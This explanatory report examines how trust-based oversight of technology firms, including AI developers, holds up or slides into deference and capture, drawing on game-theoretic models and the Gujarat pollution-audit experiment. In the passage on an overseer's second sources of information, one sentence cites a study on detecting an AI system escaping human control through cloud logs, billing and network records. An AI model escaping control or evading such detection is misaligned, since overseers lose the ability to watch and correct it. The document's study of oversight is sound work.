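# How trust-based oversight of technology firms holds up or degrades over time

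## What trust-based oversight is and how its failure would show

In trust-based oversight, a government body relies mainly on a firm's willingness to let officials or outside experts examine its products, to disclose its own mistakes and to fix the problems the examiners find. The government has little or no legal power to compel any of this. Such arrangements exist in aviation, nuclear power, banking, telecommunications and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The overseer in each case is the public body that checks the firm, or an assessor acting for it.

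All of them face the same problem, which is that the firm knows more than the government. AI developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this stays undisclosed. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. The gap is widest for AI systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that outsiders learn what the company decides to tell them about these systems, and that regulators need information they could only force the company to disclose if they already had oversight.

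In some other industries, the government does not have to rely on firms to volunteer information. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must file trial plans and results with the regulator before and during testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which runs cars into walls and publishes the results. The agency can test a car without depending on the manufacturer's candour, while officials with no power to compel a firm see only what it chooses to show them.

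### The forms it takes

Six forms recur, and one arrangement often combines several of them.

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm to a government that carries no legal penalty if the firm breaks it. In September 2026 leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it created no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.
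- An access agreement lets the overseer examine something that the public cannot yet see. Under a White House framework of August 2026, according to Masnick (2026), in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, developers may submit new models to the federal government up to 30 days before release, if they choose.
- Self-reporting with leniency offers a firm lighter treatment for disclosing its own breaches. An airline that reports and fixes a violation under the US Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary disclosure programmes, which Mills and Reiss discuss in a chapter of *Trust in regulatory regimes*, can avoid a fine.
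- Delegated oversight puts the firm's own staff to work on the government's behalf. The same aviation agency lets Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft.
- Third-party assessment brings in an outside organisation, which the firm often chooses or pays. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports.
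- Information sharing is an exchange of warnings. Companies and government agencies pass each other the technical traces of cyberattacks, for example.

In some of these arrangements, the overseer has a backstop power, which is a legal power to compel, punish or take over that it holds in reserve while cooperation lasts. The aviation agency can fine an airline or ground its aircraft, so an airline that discloses a fault knows the agency could use those powers instead of relying on its cooperation. The White House accord has no such power behind it.

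Two public bodies that test AI models will come up again. The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the longer name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both bodies test frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time, and both need a developer's consent to test a model before its release.

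### Why governments choose it

The simplest reason for trust-based oversight is speed. Six executives can sign a two-page accord in an afternoon, while passing a statute takes years. The White House text leaves open the possibility of later legislation.

Governments are shorter of expertise than of time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, adapt to new kinds of model and match the industry's pace. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models or promote such assessment, and they use the point to argue for private auditors. But *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of how public bodies buy AI systems, also says that officials have limited access to technical expertise and base their decisions largely on what vendors tell them.

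Fixed rules look even worse when a technology changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep altering the model and the software around it. A rule that prescribes one particular test goes out of date just as quickly. Cost matters too. The criminologist John Braithwaite, one of the main theorists of cooperative regulation, presents it as a way to use cheaper forms of control than state command. But in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005), he adds that it still needs a "big stick" in reserve and that big sticks are expensive. A government that hopes to host an industry also fears that strict demands will send firms, or their newest products, to another country.

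Besides being a less expensive substitute for law, cooperation can reveal problems that legal demands miss. A willing engineer can mention a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas a legal demand brings in only the documents it specifies, and the overseer has to know what to specify. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025. It would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and a system used only inside a company gives them no outward sign.

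Some evidence suggests that goodwill leads to deeper access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of AI models get only the access of an ordinary user, while a small number of collaborations with government institutes have reached internal documents and the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Testing by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Firms get government help in return. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and government expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Firms have reason to want that help, and officials would find it hard to give it to a company they are treating as a suspect.

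Research on older industries has reached similar findings. A conference outline from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) cites work from 1994 in which firms complied more when they believed inspectors trusted them. It also cites a 2009 study in which regulators who began to act out of distrust set off a vicious cycle of bad relations and worse compliance.

### Cooperation, deference and breakdown

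Trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other party, in the definition that Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024) take from earlier research in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*. An overseer that relies on a firm's candour accepts this vulnerability, since it may never know if the firm conceals something. It can still keep checking on the firm. Verhoest and colleagues surveyed people who deal professionally with regulators of finance, food safety and data protection in nine European countries, and found that high trust and high distrust can exist together. The survey measured views of the regulators, not the regulators' views of firms, so it is only indirect evidence here, but it does weaken the common assumption that more watchfulness always means less trust. *Trust in regulatory relations* (Six, 2013) reaches a similar position by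 theory, with a model in which a regulator's trust in a firm and its control of that firm complement each other.

In honest cooperation, the firm discloses things that hurt it and the overseer keeps checking. People easily confuse this with deference, where meetings may be just as friendly but the overseer accepts the firm's account without testing it or acting on its own doubts. Even an overseer that finds a fault, records it and believes it is real is deferring if it lets the firm carry on.

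Breakdown is easier to see because one side withdraws, or the government turns to coercion and cooperation ends. It is not always the worse outcome, since a public break protects people better than a friendly relationship does if the firm has been hiding a danger. Coercion alone is not breakdown, because an overseer may compel an answer on one point and keep working with the firm on the rest.

Capture is one possible explanation for an overseer's deferential conduct. An overseer is captured when rewards, dependence on firms' information or a shared outlook steadily shift its decisions towards the interests of those it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more narrowly, requiring that the industry intend the shift and act to bring it about. They think observers diagnose capture far too readily, so they ask anyone who alleges it to give a contestable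 account of the public interest, and to show that policy shifted away from it and that industry action was strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of that shift. Their standard can miss cases in trust-based oversight, where an overseer that learns everything from the firm may come to see the world as the firm does without anyone having planned it. Their caution is still sound, because an overseer may also defer when it has too few staff or no powers. It is therefore safer to speak of deference unless someone has shown that influence was at work.

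Carpenter and Moss also stress that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which rules and enforcement become weaker than the law or the public interest requires. An overseer with few rules to enforce can weaken in a similar way, by examining less and drawing fewer or weaker conclusions.

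### Six tests

A lack of scandal does not show whether oversight is working. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that as it aged it would come to share the railroads' view. Such a regulator would produce little scandal. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence only of what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted. They also caution that when nobody opposes a policy, the cause may be capture, inertia, institutions that make change difficult, or public support.

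The results of oversight are also hard to interpret. A regulator works by changing what other people do, so its effects take time to appear and are hard to separate from other influences, as Verhoest and colleagues note. Several years without an accident may reflect good oversight, careful firms or luck. It makes more sense to look at what the overseer does, using six questions whose answers an outsider can observe, at least in principle.

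1. Who chooses what the overseer examines? AI developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, Brundage and colleagues found, usually through individual contracts whose terms few outsiders see. The choice matters because the product on offer may not be the risky one. Companies often run internal versions of their models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions they sell.

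2. Does the overseer make adverse findings, meaning conclusions that the firm would have preferred it not to reach or publish? How much a clean record reveals depends on how common faults are. Suppose an overseer examines twenty products. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that a competent examiner would notice, twenty clean results will happen about 12 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in four, they will happen about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the examiner deserves more suspicion than the products deserve praise.

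3. Does anyone publish the findings? Part of an assessment may have to stay secret, and Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies release redacted versions while boards and, in some cases, regulators see the whole. The telling detail is who holds the pen when the redacting starts. Secrecy can also cover the yardstick itself: the White House decided to share its method for vetting frontier models only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which leaves outsiders unable to judge what a pass would mean.

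4. Does anything follow from the findings? A repair before release is good evidence of honest cooperation, but a cheap repair shows less than a delayed launch or an abandoned feature does. The White House accord leaves the follow-up to an internal team and a committee of the company's own board, so the public would hear of a neglected fault only if someone inside spoke.

5. Does the overseer have a second source of information? Its own tests, whistleblowers, customers and suppliers can all serve. Public evidence goes only so far: *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system escaping human control, concludes that the most important traces would probably lie in cloud providers' logs, billing records and network data, all in private hands. Some facts, such as where training data came from, can originate only with the developer, as *Key Institutional Considerations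 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* goes further and holds that regulation with only two parties in it, the state and business, will fall to money unless some third party joins.

6. Can the overseer escalate? In their 1992 book Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed combining persuasion with sanctions. Braithwaite pictures the result as a pyramid, with cheap and gentle measures at the base and harsher ones above, which the regulator climbs towards only as the gentler ones fail. The steps in between matter as much as the peak. An overseer whose only available protest is to end the arrangement loses its access by protesting, and the firm knows it.

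No single answer settles the matter, and some answers are available sooner than others. The agreement often sets out who picks the sample, whether a second source exists and what powers the overseer holds in reserve, so an outsider who can obtain it can check these on the day the parties sign. Evidence about findings, publication and consequences takes years to accumulate. A slide into deference would appear there first, because an overseer can keep all its original rights and gradually stop using them.

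## Theory: when honest cooperation is stable and when overseers are captured

A firm that discloses a fault suffers the consequences immediately, while its reward, mostly lighter treatment by the overseer, comes later and only if the relationship lasts. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, analysed this bargain as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. In each round, the firm complies or evades, and the agency enforces flexibly or insists on every rule. Neither learns the other's choice until the round is over.

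Scholz's figures mix two Californian air-pollution cases with hypothetical ones. Where the firm and the agency cooperated, the firm spent perhaps $2 million a year and cut its emissions by an estimated 100 tons. Where they fought, the firm probably spent more than $3 million a year and cut 75 tons at best. Scholz then supposes that a firm could mislead a trusting agency, spending $1 million and cutting only 50 tons. An agency could also accept a firm's voluntary improvements and then still demand the legally required equipment, which would cost the firm $4 million and cut 125 tons. If the two sides deal with each other only once, each is safer assuming the other will take advantage of its cooperation, so they fight.

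Repetition can change this if the agency plays tit for tat. It begins by cooperating, then treats a firm strictly after any round of evasion and flexibly after any round of compliance. A firm that cheats gains in that round but loses from strict treatment in the next.

### How much detection honesty needs

Scholz assumes at first that the agency always finds out what the firm did. An overseer that relies on a firm's candour often does not, so the calculation needs a chance of detection. Five quantities are enough:

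- R is the firm's payoff in each round while it is honest and the overseer trusts it.
- T is its payoff in a round in which it cheats a trusting overseer.
- P is its payoff in each round after trust has collapsed.
- d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on the next round compared with this one.
- q is the chance that the overseer catches a cheat at the end of the round.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose an overseer who catches a firm cheating never trusts it again. A firm that stays honest forever earns R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

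If it cheats once, it gains T − R now. With probability q it then earns P instead of R in every later round. Seen from today, that stream of losses is worth d(R − P) / (1 − d). Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × d(R − P) / (1 − d) ≥ T − R

Rearranging gives the chance of detection that honesty needs:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The same condition applies to a firm that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it. When detection is certain (q = 1), the formula reduces to d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), one of the conditions Scholz derives.

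Take T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. A firm that cheats gains 2 now and, if the overseer catches it, loses 2 in every later round. With d = 0.8, the later rounds together count four times as much as the present one, so a detection chance of 0.25 is enough to deter cheating. With d = 0.5, they count only as much as the present one, and the overseer has to catch every cheat. Below 0.5, even certain detection does not deter the firm. Scholz's pollution figures give the same thresholds, because the firm in his example saves $1 million by cheating and loses $1 million a year once trust is gone.

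| Situation | T | R | P | d | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient firm | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Short horizon | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Bigger prize for cheating | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Overseer demands more of honest firms | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Harsher treatment after a breach | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Harsher treatment, short horizon | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

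Scholz defines the weight d as the ordinary discount factor for future money multiplied by the firm's estimate of the chance that there will be another round. A cost of capital of 20 per cent, which Scholz takes as typical of industrial corporations at the time, gives a discount factor of roughly 0.8. If the firm sees only a five-in-eight chance that the arrangement will survive until the next round, d drops to 0.5. An approaching election or a rumour that ministers will close the agency can therefore make a firm less honest even while every official is still at work. Scholz adds that a firm that expects cooperation to stop being worthwhile at some later date has reason to abandon it before then.

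A race between firms raises the detection needed in two ways. The prize for launching first makes T larger, and a firm that fears dropping out of the race has little reason to care about later rounds. Scholz makes the second point about firms near bankruptcy, and cites research with Syng Rhee in which firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law.

Slow detection also makes honesty harder to sustain. If an overseer needs two years instead of one to learn what a firm did, Scholz's patient firm weighs the consequence at 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the chance of detection needed to keep it honest rises from 0.25 to 0.56. Forgiveness has a similar effect. If the overseer restores trust two rounds after a breach, the required chance is about 0.69, and if the overseer does so after one round, no chance is high enough. An overseer that cannot do without the firm's cooperation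 for long is therefore in a weak position even when it detects a breach.

Scholz's results suggest that more pressure on firms can make cooperation harder to sustain. In one numerical example, the firm cooperates if its weight on the future exceeds 0.67. The threshold rises to 0.92 when the agency gets better at extracting compliance from firms that already cooperate, because those firms lose some of the freedom from close supervision that cooperation gave them. It falls to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms meet the same goals 10 per cent more cheaply. Penalties help only to the extent that they differ with conduct, so a heavier fine on honest and dishonest firms alike does not change the threshold.

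The overseer can also break the bargain. Scholz imagines an agency that saves effort on cooperative firms and uses it to scrutinise all firms more closely. Once every firm cooperates, the agency uses its whole budget to scrutinise firms that cooperated to avoid such scrutiny. Each firm still does better individually by complying, but the firms have a collective reason to resist.

### The enforcement pyramid

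Under tit for tat, the overseer can only trust or punish. The pyramid of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite adds steps in between. *Responsive regulation in practice* (van der Heijden, 2020) describes a typical pyramid that starts with explaining the rule, moves up through warning letters and civil penalties, and ends with criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. The regulator moves back down when the firm starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite draw a second pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and rises to direct state command. In the game, the upper steps lower P, and the table shows how much that helps when detection is poor.

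Their case for starting gently rests more on executives' mixed motives than on payoffs. They argue that executives have a profit-seeking side and a law-abiding side, and that the situation affects which one prevails. When the profit-seeking side prevails, firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes loses the goodwill of people who meant to comply, teaches an industry to fight back through legal loopholes, and spends its money on litigation. They write that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Scholz quotes a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in America's wartime price-control office, that about 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule, 5 per cent will always disobey, and the other 75 per cent will probably obey if the threat to punish the 5 per cent is convincing.

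The pyramid has a mixed record in practice. Van der Heijden screened more than a thousand articles and found 24 separate applications of Ayres and Braithwaite's ideas with directly observed results. Eight did better than the alternatives and six did worse. In the other ten, the result depended on how officials applied the approach, how firms experienced it and what other reforms were under way. Firms that knew the rules poorly tended to see escalation as bullying. Officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reversed the order. They enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first and relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply, and energy savings rose. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) suggests that results vary because the strategy works best where the law matches what people already think is right.

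Overseers without strong powers of their own cannot escalate to severe sanctions by themselves. Braithwaite considered this problem in poor countries whose governments struggle to confront large corporations, and proposed a pyramid of "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in other organisations to add pressure. This can work for an overseer with no backstop power, provided it is allowed to tell those organisations what it has found.

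### Why the conditions for cooperation also favour capture

Tit for tat is easier when a firm and its regulator deal with each other repeatedly, officials have discretion and the regulator covers only one industry. These conditions also give the firm time and opportunity to win officials over. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) observe in *Tripartism* that the usual defences against capture and corruption (less discretion, agencies that cover many industries and regular staff rotation) therefore also damage cooperation.

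They model capture as a change in the overseer's payoffs. Suppose an overseer gives weight a to the firm's payoff and 1 − a to its own, and let S be what a party gets when it cooperates and the other cheats. The overseer's net gain from turning on an honest firm is then:

(1 − a)(T − R) − a(R − S)

and its net gain from punishing a cheat is:

(1 − a)(P − S) − a(T − P)

The overseer's temptation to harass an honest firm and its will to punish a cheat both shrink as a grows. With the earlier payoffs and S = −2, the temptation to harass disappears once a passes 0.29, while the will to punish lasts until 0.43. Between those values the overseer leaves honest firms alone but still retaliates against dishonest ones, and everybody is better off than under mutual hostility. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite conclude, to their own surprise, that some capture is desirable. Above 0.43 the overseer tolerates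 cheating and the firm cheats. The safe range depends on the payoffs, however. With S = 0 the will to punish disappears at 0.2, well before the temptation to harass does at 0.4, and no degree of capture helps.

In most agencies, the main risk is leniency. Ayres and Braithwaite cite more than thirty studies in which regulators preferred cooperation, and a survey of 96 Australian agencies which found that a third had not prosecuted anyone in three years. The most likely kind of capture, in their view, is therefore one that makes the overseer unwilling to retaliate and so spoils a relationship that was working well.

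### Adding a third party

Their remedy, tripartism, puts a public interest group beside the regulator and the firm. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If a captured regulator will not punish a firm that cheats, the group can. The evidence it gathers can also justify moving up the pyramid.

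Firms may also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that its position should be contestable, so that rivals can replace it if it grows too friendly with firms. A group can also exert some influence through the threat of attending meetings. In the early 1980s, when one of them was at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, it had the resources to sit on only about fifty standard-setting committees at a time. It declined seats on some others "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes. The standards body had reason to warn the federation about important issues, since the federation would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble.

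*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. This objection has force because group leaders have careers and donors of their own, and a group that gains attention from conflict may wreck a sensible compromise. In reply, Ayres and Braithwaite cite Joel Rogers, who argued that groups behave destructively when they are weak, because a group with no secure future has no reason to protect a long relationship. An impatient firm cheats for the same reason. They also discuss ways to make the choice of group more democratic, such as party manifestos that name the groups or vouchers that citizens assign to them.

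Wansley (2019) instead proposes giving more power to interest groups that stand to profit from good regulation. Insurers, for example, pay when accidents happen and have pressed for tough safety standards. Such groups have money and staff, but they will push for good regulation only where their profits and the public interest coincide.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Contestability works if rivals can judge how well the chosen group is doing, but they cannot if the group has signed a confidentiality agreement and nobody else may see the evidence. Much trust-based oversight concerns this kind of information. There is also little practical experience with tripartism. Only two of the 24 applications in van der Heijden's review involved it, and Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical.

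### What a firm's silence reveals

So far, the overseer has had to detect cheating. Economists who study voluntary disclosure ask whether it can instead learn from what a firm chooses not to disclose. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, an overseer can infer from a firm's silence that the firm is withholding unfavorable information.

Suppose each firm knows its product's safety score, and all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. A firm can prove its score or say nothing, but it cannot forge one. If the overseer assumes that silent firms are average, it rates them at 50, so every firm above 50 discloses. The firms still silent now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This continues until only a firm with a score of zero has nothing to gain by disclosing. The overseer does not need the power to compel disclosure, as long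 as it assumes that any silent firm has the lowest possible score.

Ronald Dye found the weak point in 1985. The argument fails if the overseer cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose, because a firm with bad results can then pass for one that has no results. Let p be the chance that a firm has evidence, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Firms with evidence disclose if their score is above some cut-off x. The silent firms are a mixture of uninformed ones, with an average of 0.5, and informed ones below x, with an average of x/2. At the cut-off a firm gains nothing either way, so x must equal the average score of the silent group:

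x = ((1 − p)/2 + px²/2) / (1 − p + px)

This simplifies to px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0. If half of all firms have evidence, the cut-off is about 0.41, so an informed firm hides any score below 41 out of 100 and the overseer rates the firm at 41. If 90 per cent have evidence, the cut-off is 0.24. Even at 99 per cent it is 0.09, so a small doubt about whether a firm has evidence still lets informed firms hide scores below 9.

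An overseer can reduce that doubt without seeing any results by requiring firms to run certain tests and record that they ran them. Otherwise, firms have a reason not to look for faults. Firms may also stay silent because disclosure would harm them, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. If rivals learn from a disclosed result, and this harms the firm as much as losing 10 points would, firms scoring below 20 stay silent even when everyone knows they have results. A firm that cites commercial secrecy may therefore have a real reason for it and also be hiding a fault.

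All of this depends on a sceptical overseer. If officials treat silence as a sign that all is well, firms with poor results lose nothing by keeping quiet, and those with good results gain little by proving them. Deference then removes the pressure to disclose, even if the rules stay the same.

### Voluntary agreements under the threat of law

Governments can also press firms by threatening to legislate. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this in 1998 for environmental agreements. If a law would cost an industry $100 million and the industry thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it will pass, the industry should be willing to spend up to $30 million on a voluntary agreement that makes the law unnecessary. The government should accept any agreement that does at least as much good as a 30 per cent chance of the law. Firms can often reach a goal more cheaply in their own way, so there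 is usually an agreement that both sides would accept.

Bargaining power determines where in that range the deal falls. A government that bargains well can get firms to spend close to $30 million, while firms that dictate the terms will offer just enough for the government to accept. If the chance of legislation falls to 10 per cent, the most that firms will spend falls to $10 million. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could leave the environment better or worse protected, depending on who holds the bargaining power, how serious the threat is and how costly it is to raise public money.

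On this reasoning, the prospect of legislation after the White House accord matters only as much as the companies believe in it. An agreement can also weaken the threat behind it, because legislators who think the problem is under control turn to other issues. A firm that notices this has less reason to keep its promise than it had to make it. In an industry of several firms, a law would apply to all of them, so each would like the others to do the work of preventing it.

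### Reward, dependence and shared outlook

Economists' work on capture by reward begins with George Stigler, whose 1971 article treated regulation as something an industry acquires and runs mainly for its own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise and offer politicians support, while members of the public, who each have little at stake, do not. Carpenter and Moss object to the evidence Stigler's followers have offered. Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, but almost any regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

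In Scholz's pollution example, strict enforcement is worth 25 more tons to the agency than flexible enforcement, whether or not the firm complies. If the political support the agency gets for flexible enforcement is worth 26 tons, it goes easy on everyone, and firms have no reason to comply. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture. Groups that benefit from regulation can also destroy cooperation by accusing officials of favouritism whenever they are flexible.

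In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model, a legislature relies on an agency to report on a firm. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can suppress but not invent, and the firm may reward it for claiming to have found nothing. Suppose suppression is worth $10 million to the firm, and officials value each dollar the firm spends on favours at 50 cents because the favours have to be indirect. The legislature must then make an honest report worth at least $5 million to the agency, or reduce what the firm stands to gain from suppression. Dye's problem applies to the agency too, since nobody outside can tell whether it found nothing or kept quiet. Carpenter and Moss point out that Laffont and Tirole's 1992 book offers no empirical test of the theory, and they doubt that the models apply to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

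Officials can be captured without being rewarded, because an official who learns about a product only from its maker also picks up the maker's idea of which fixes are practical. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) warns that policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data and cooperation leaves them open to exploitation by sophisticated interest groups. Excess information can also lead to capture. In a 2010 article on "information capture", Wendy Wagner described how firms can give an agency more technical material than its staff or any public interest group can work through.

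Regulators can also come to share an industry's outlook without gaining anything from it or being short of facts. James Kwak, writing in 2014 about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, proposed that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. The Roosevelt Institute similarly argues that policymakers from the same class background as economic elites come to judge the economy as those elites do. Kwak's mechanism is plausible but hard to test, because regulators may also agree with bankers when the bankers are right.

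The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A ban on later jobs in the industry removes a reward but leaves officials just as dependent on the firm's data. Independent testing gives regulators another source of data but does not change whom they instinctively believe.

### The evaluator who needs to come back

An overseer may also go easy on a firm just to keep its access. Suppose an evaluator examines a firm's products with the firm's consent, values that access at 1 per round and discounts the future as the firm does. With d = 0.8, all its future access is worth 4. If a harsh report raises the chance of exclusion by 50 percentage points, publishing it reduces the expected value of future access by 2. The evaluator will publish only if it values the report's benefits, in reputation or in harm prevented, at more than 2. With d = 0.5, the expected loss from the same report is only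 0.5.

The more weight the parties put on the future of their relationship, the more honest the firm becomes, because it has more to lose if the overseer catches it cheating. An evaluator that depends on the firm also has more to lose, which makes it more timid. The firm does not need to make threats, because the evaluator can work out the risk of displeasing it. The evaluator may soften a sentence in one report and leave a doubtful test out of the next, and each concession will look sensible by itself.

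If an evaluator has a legal right of access, the firm cannot shut it out. Without that right, it helps if the firm would lose something by doing so, such as government expertise unavailable elsewhere. Another approach is to change who picks and pays the assessor, as a reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly have neither a legal right of access nor anything the developer would lose by excluding them, so they work on terms the developers set.

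### What the models leave out

If the condition for honesty is met, honest cooperation can last, but it is not guaranteed. Game theorists have long known that countless worse patterns can also last under the same condition, including one in which both sides cheat at first and cooperate afterwards. *Tripartism* deals with this by assuming that the players settle on the best available pattern, but real firms and overseers may settle into a mediocre one and stay there.

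There are also no ready values for the payoffs or for q, the chance of detection. Scholz left measuring the payoffs for later work. Measuring q is especially hard because an overseer sees only the cheating it catches, so a clean record is consistent with a q of zero as well as a high q. The derivation also assumes that the overseer never accuses an honest firm by mistake. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Jonathan Bendor on how uncertainty about whether the other side has cheated can undermine tit for tat, since each mistaken punishment invites retaliation.

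The firm in these models is a single decision-maker that cares only about its costs. But when Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through scandals, they found that the executives cared deeply about their own and the company's reputation, even though lasting financial damage was uncommon. Concern for reputation may therefore keep some firms honest when the formula predicts cheating. A firm may also cheat when the formula predicts honesty, because a manager who will have left before the overseer finds out has a much shorter horizon than the company does.

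A model of one overseer and one firm also leaves out anyone else who is watching. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when a regulator fined one industrial plant, other plants in its area responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. A two-party model can therefore understate the benefit of a penalty, and it may also understate the harm of visible leniency.

For dangerous technologies, the most important problem with tit for tat is that it punishes a firm only after the event. In Scholz's example, a deceived agency loses some pollution control for a round and can then respond. But if one hidden fault could cause irreversible harm, the overseer needs to find it beforehand. A detection chance of 0.25 is enough to keep a patient firm honest, but the overseer would still miss three out of four of the faults that a less patient firm concealed.

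## Controlled experiments on auditors, inspectors and self-reporting

Several researchers have sent a second examiner to the same factories, or chosen at random which firms an inspector would visit, to measure the cheating that overseers miss. Regulators usually visit firms they already suspect, so without random selection, a comparison of inspected and uninspected firms can't separate the effect of a visit from the reason for it.

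### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no auditor could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the state's Pollution Control Board could decertify any auditor who filed a false report.

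Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues heard that a plant could buy an audit for $200 to $300 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to end the audits because the board did nothing with them.

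With the board's help, the researchers took the 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to the rule and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
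- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges take readings at a sample of the other plants near the end of the second year. The auditors there did not know that anyone might check their work. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants in the band between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, and only 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in the band and 59 per cent above the limit.

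The colleges did not find the cluster of plants just under the limit that the auditors had reported, as they would have if plants were cleaning up exactly as much as the law demands. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a safe-looking figure than to measure.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
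| Dust readings re-checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Readings truly within the limit six months later | 57% | 60% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The fall therefore cannot be explained by more honest auditors joining the scheme.

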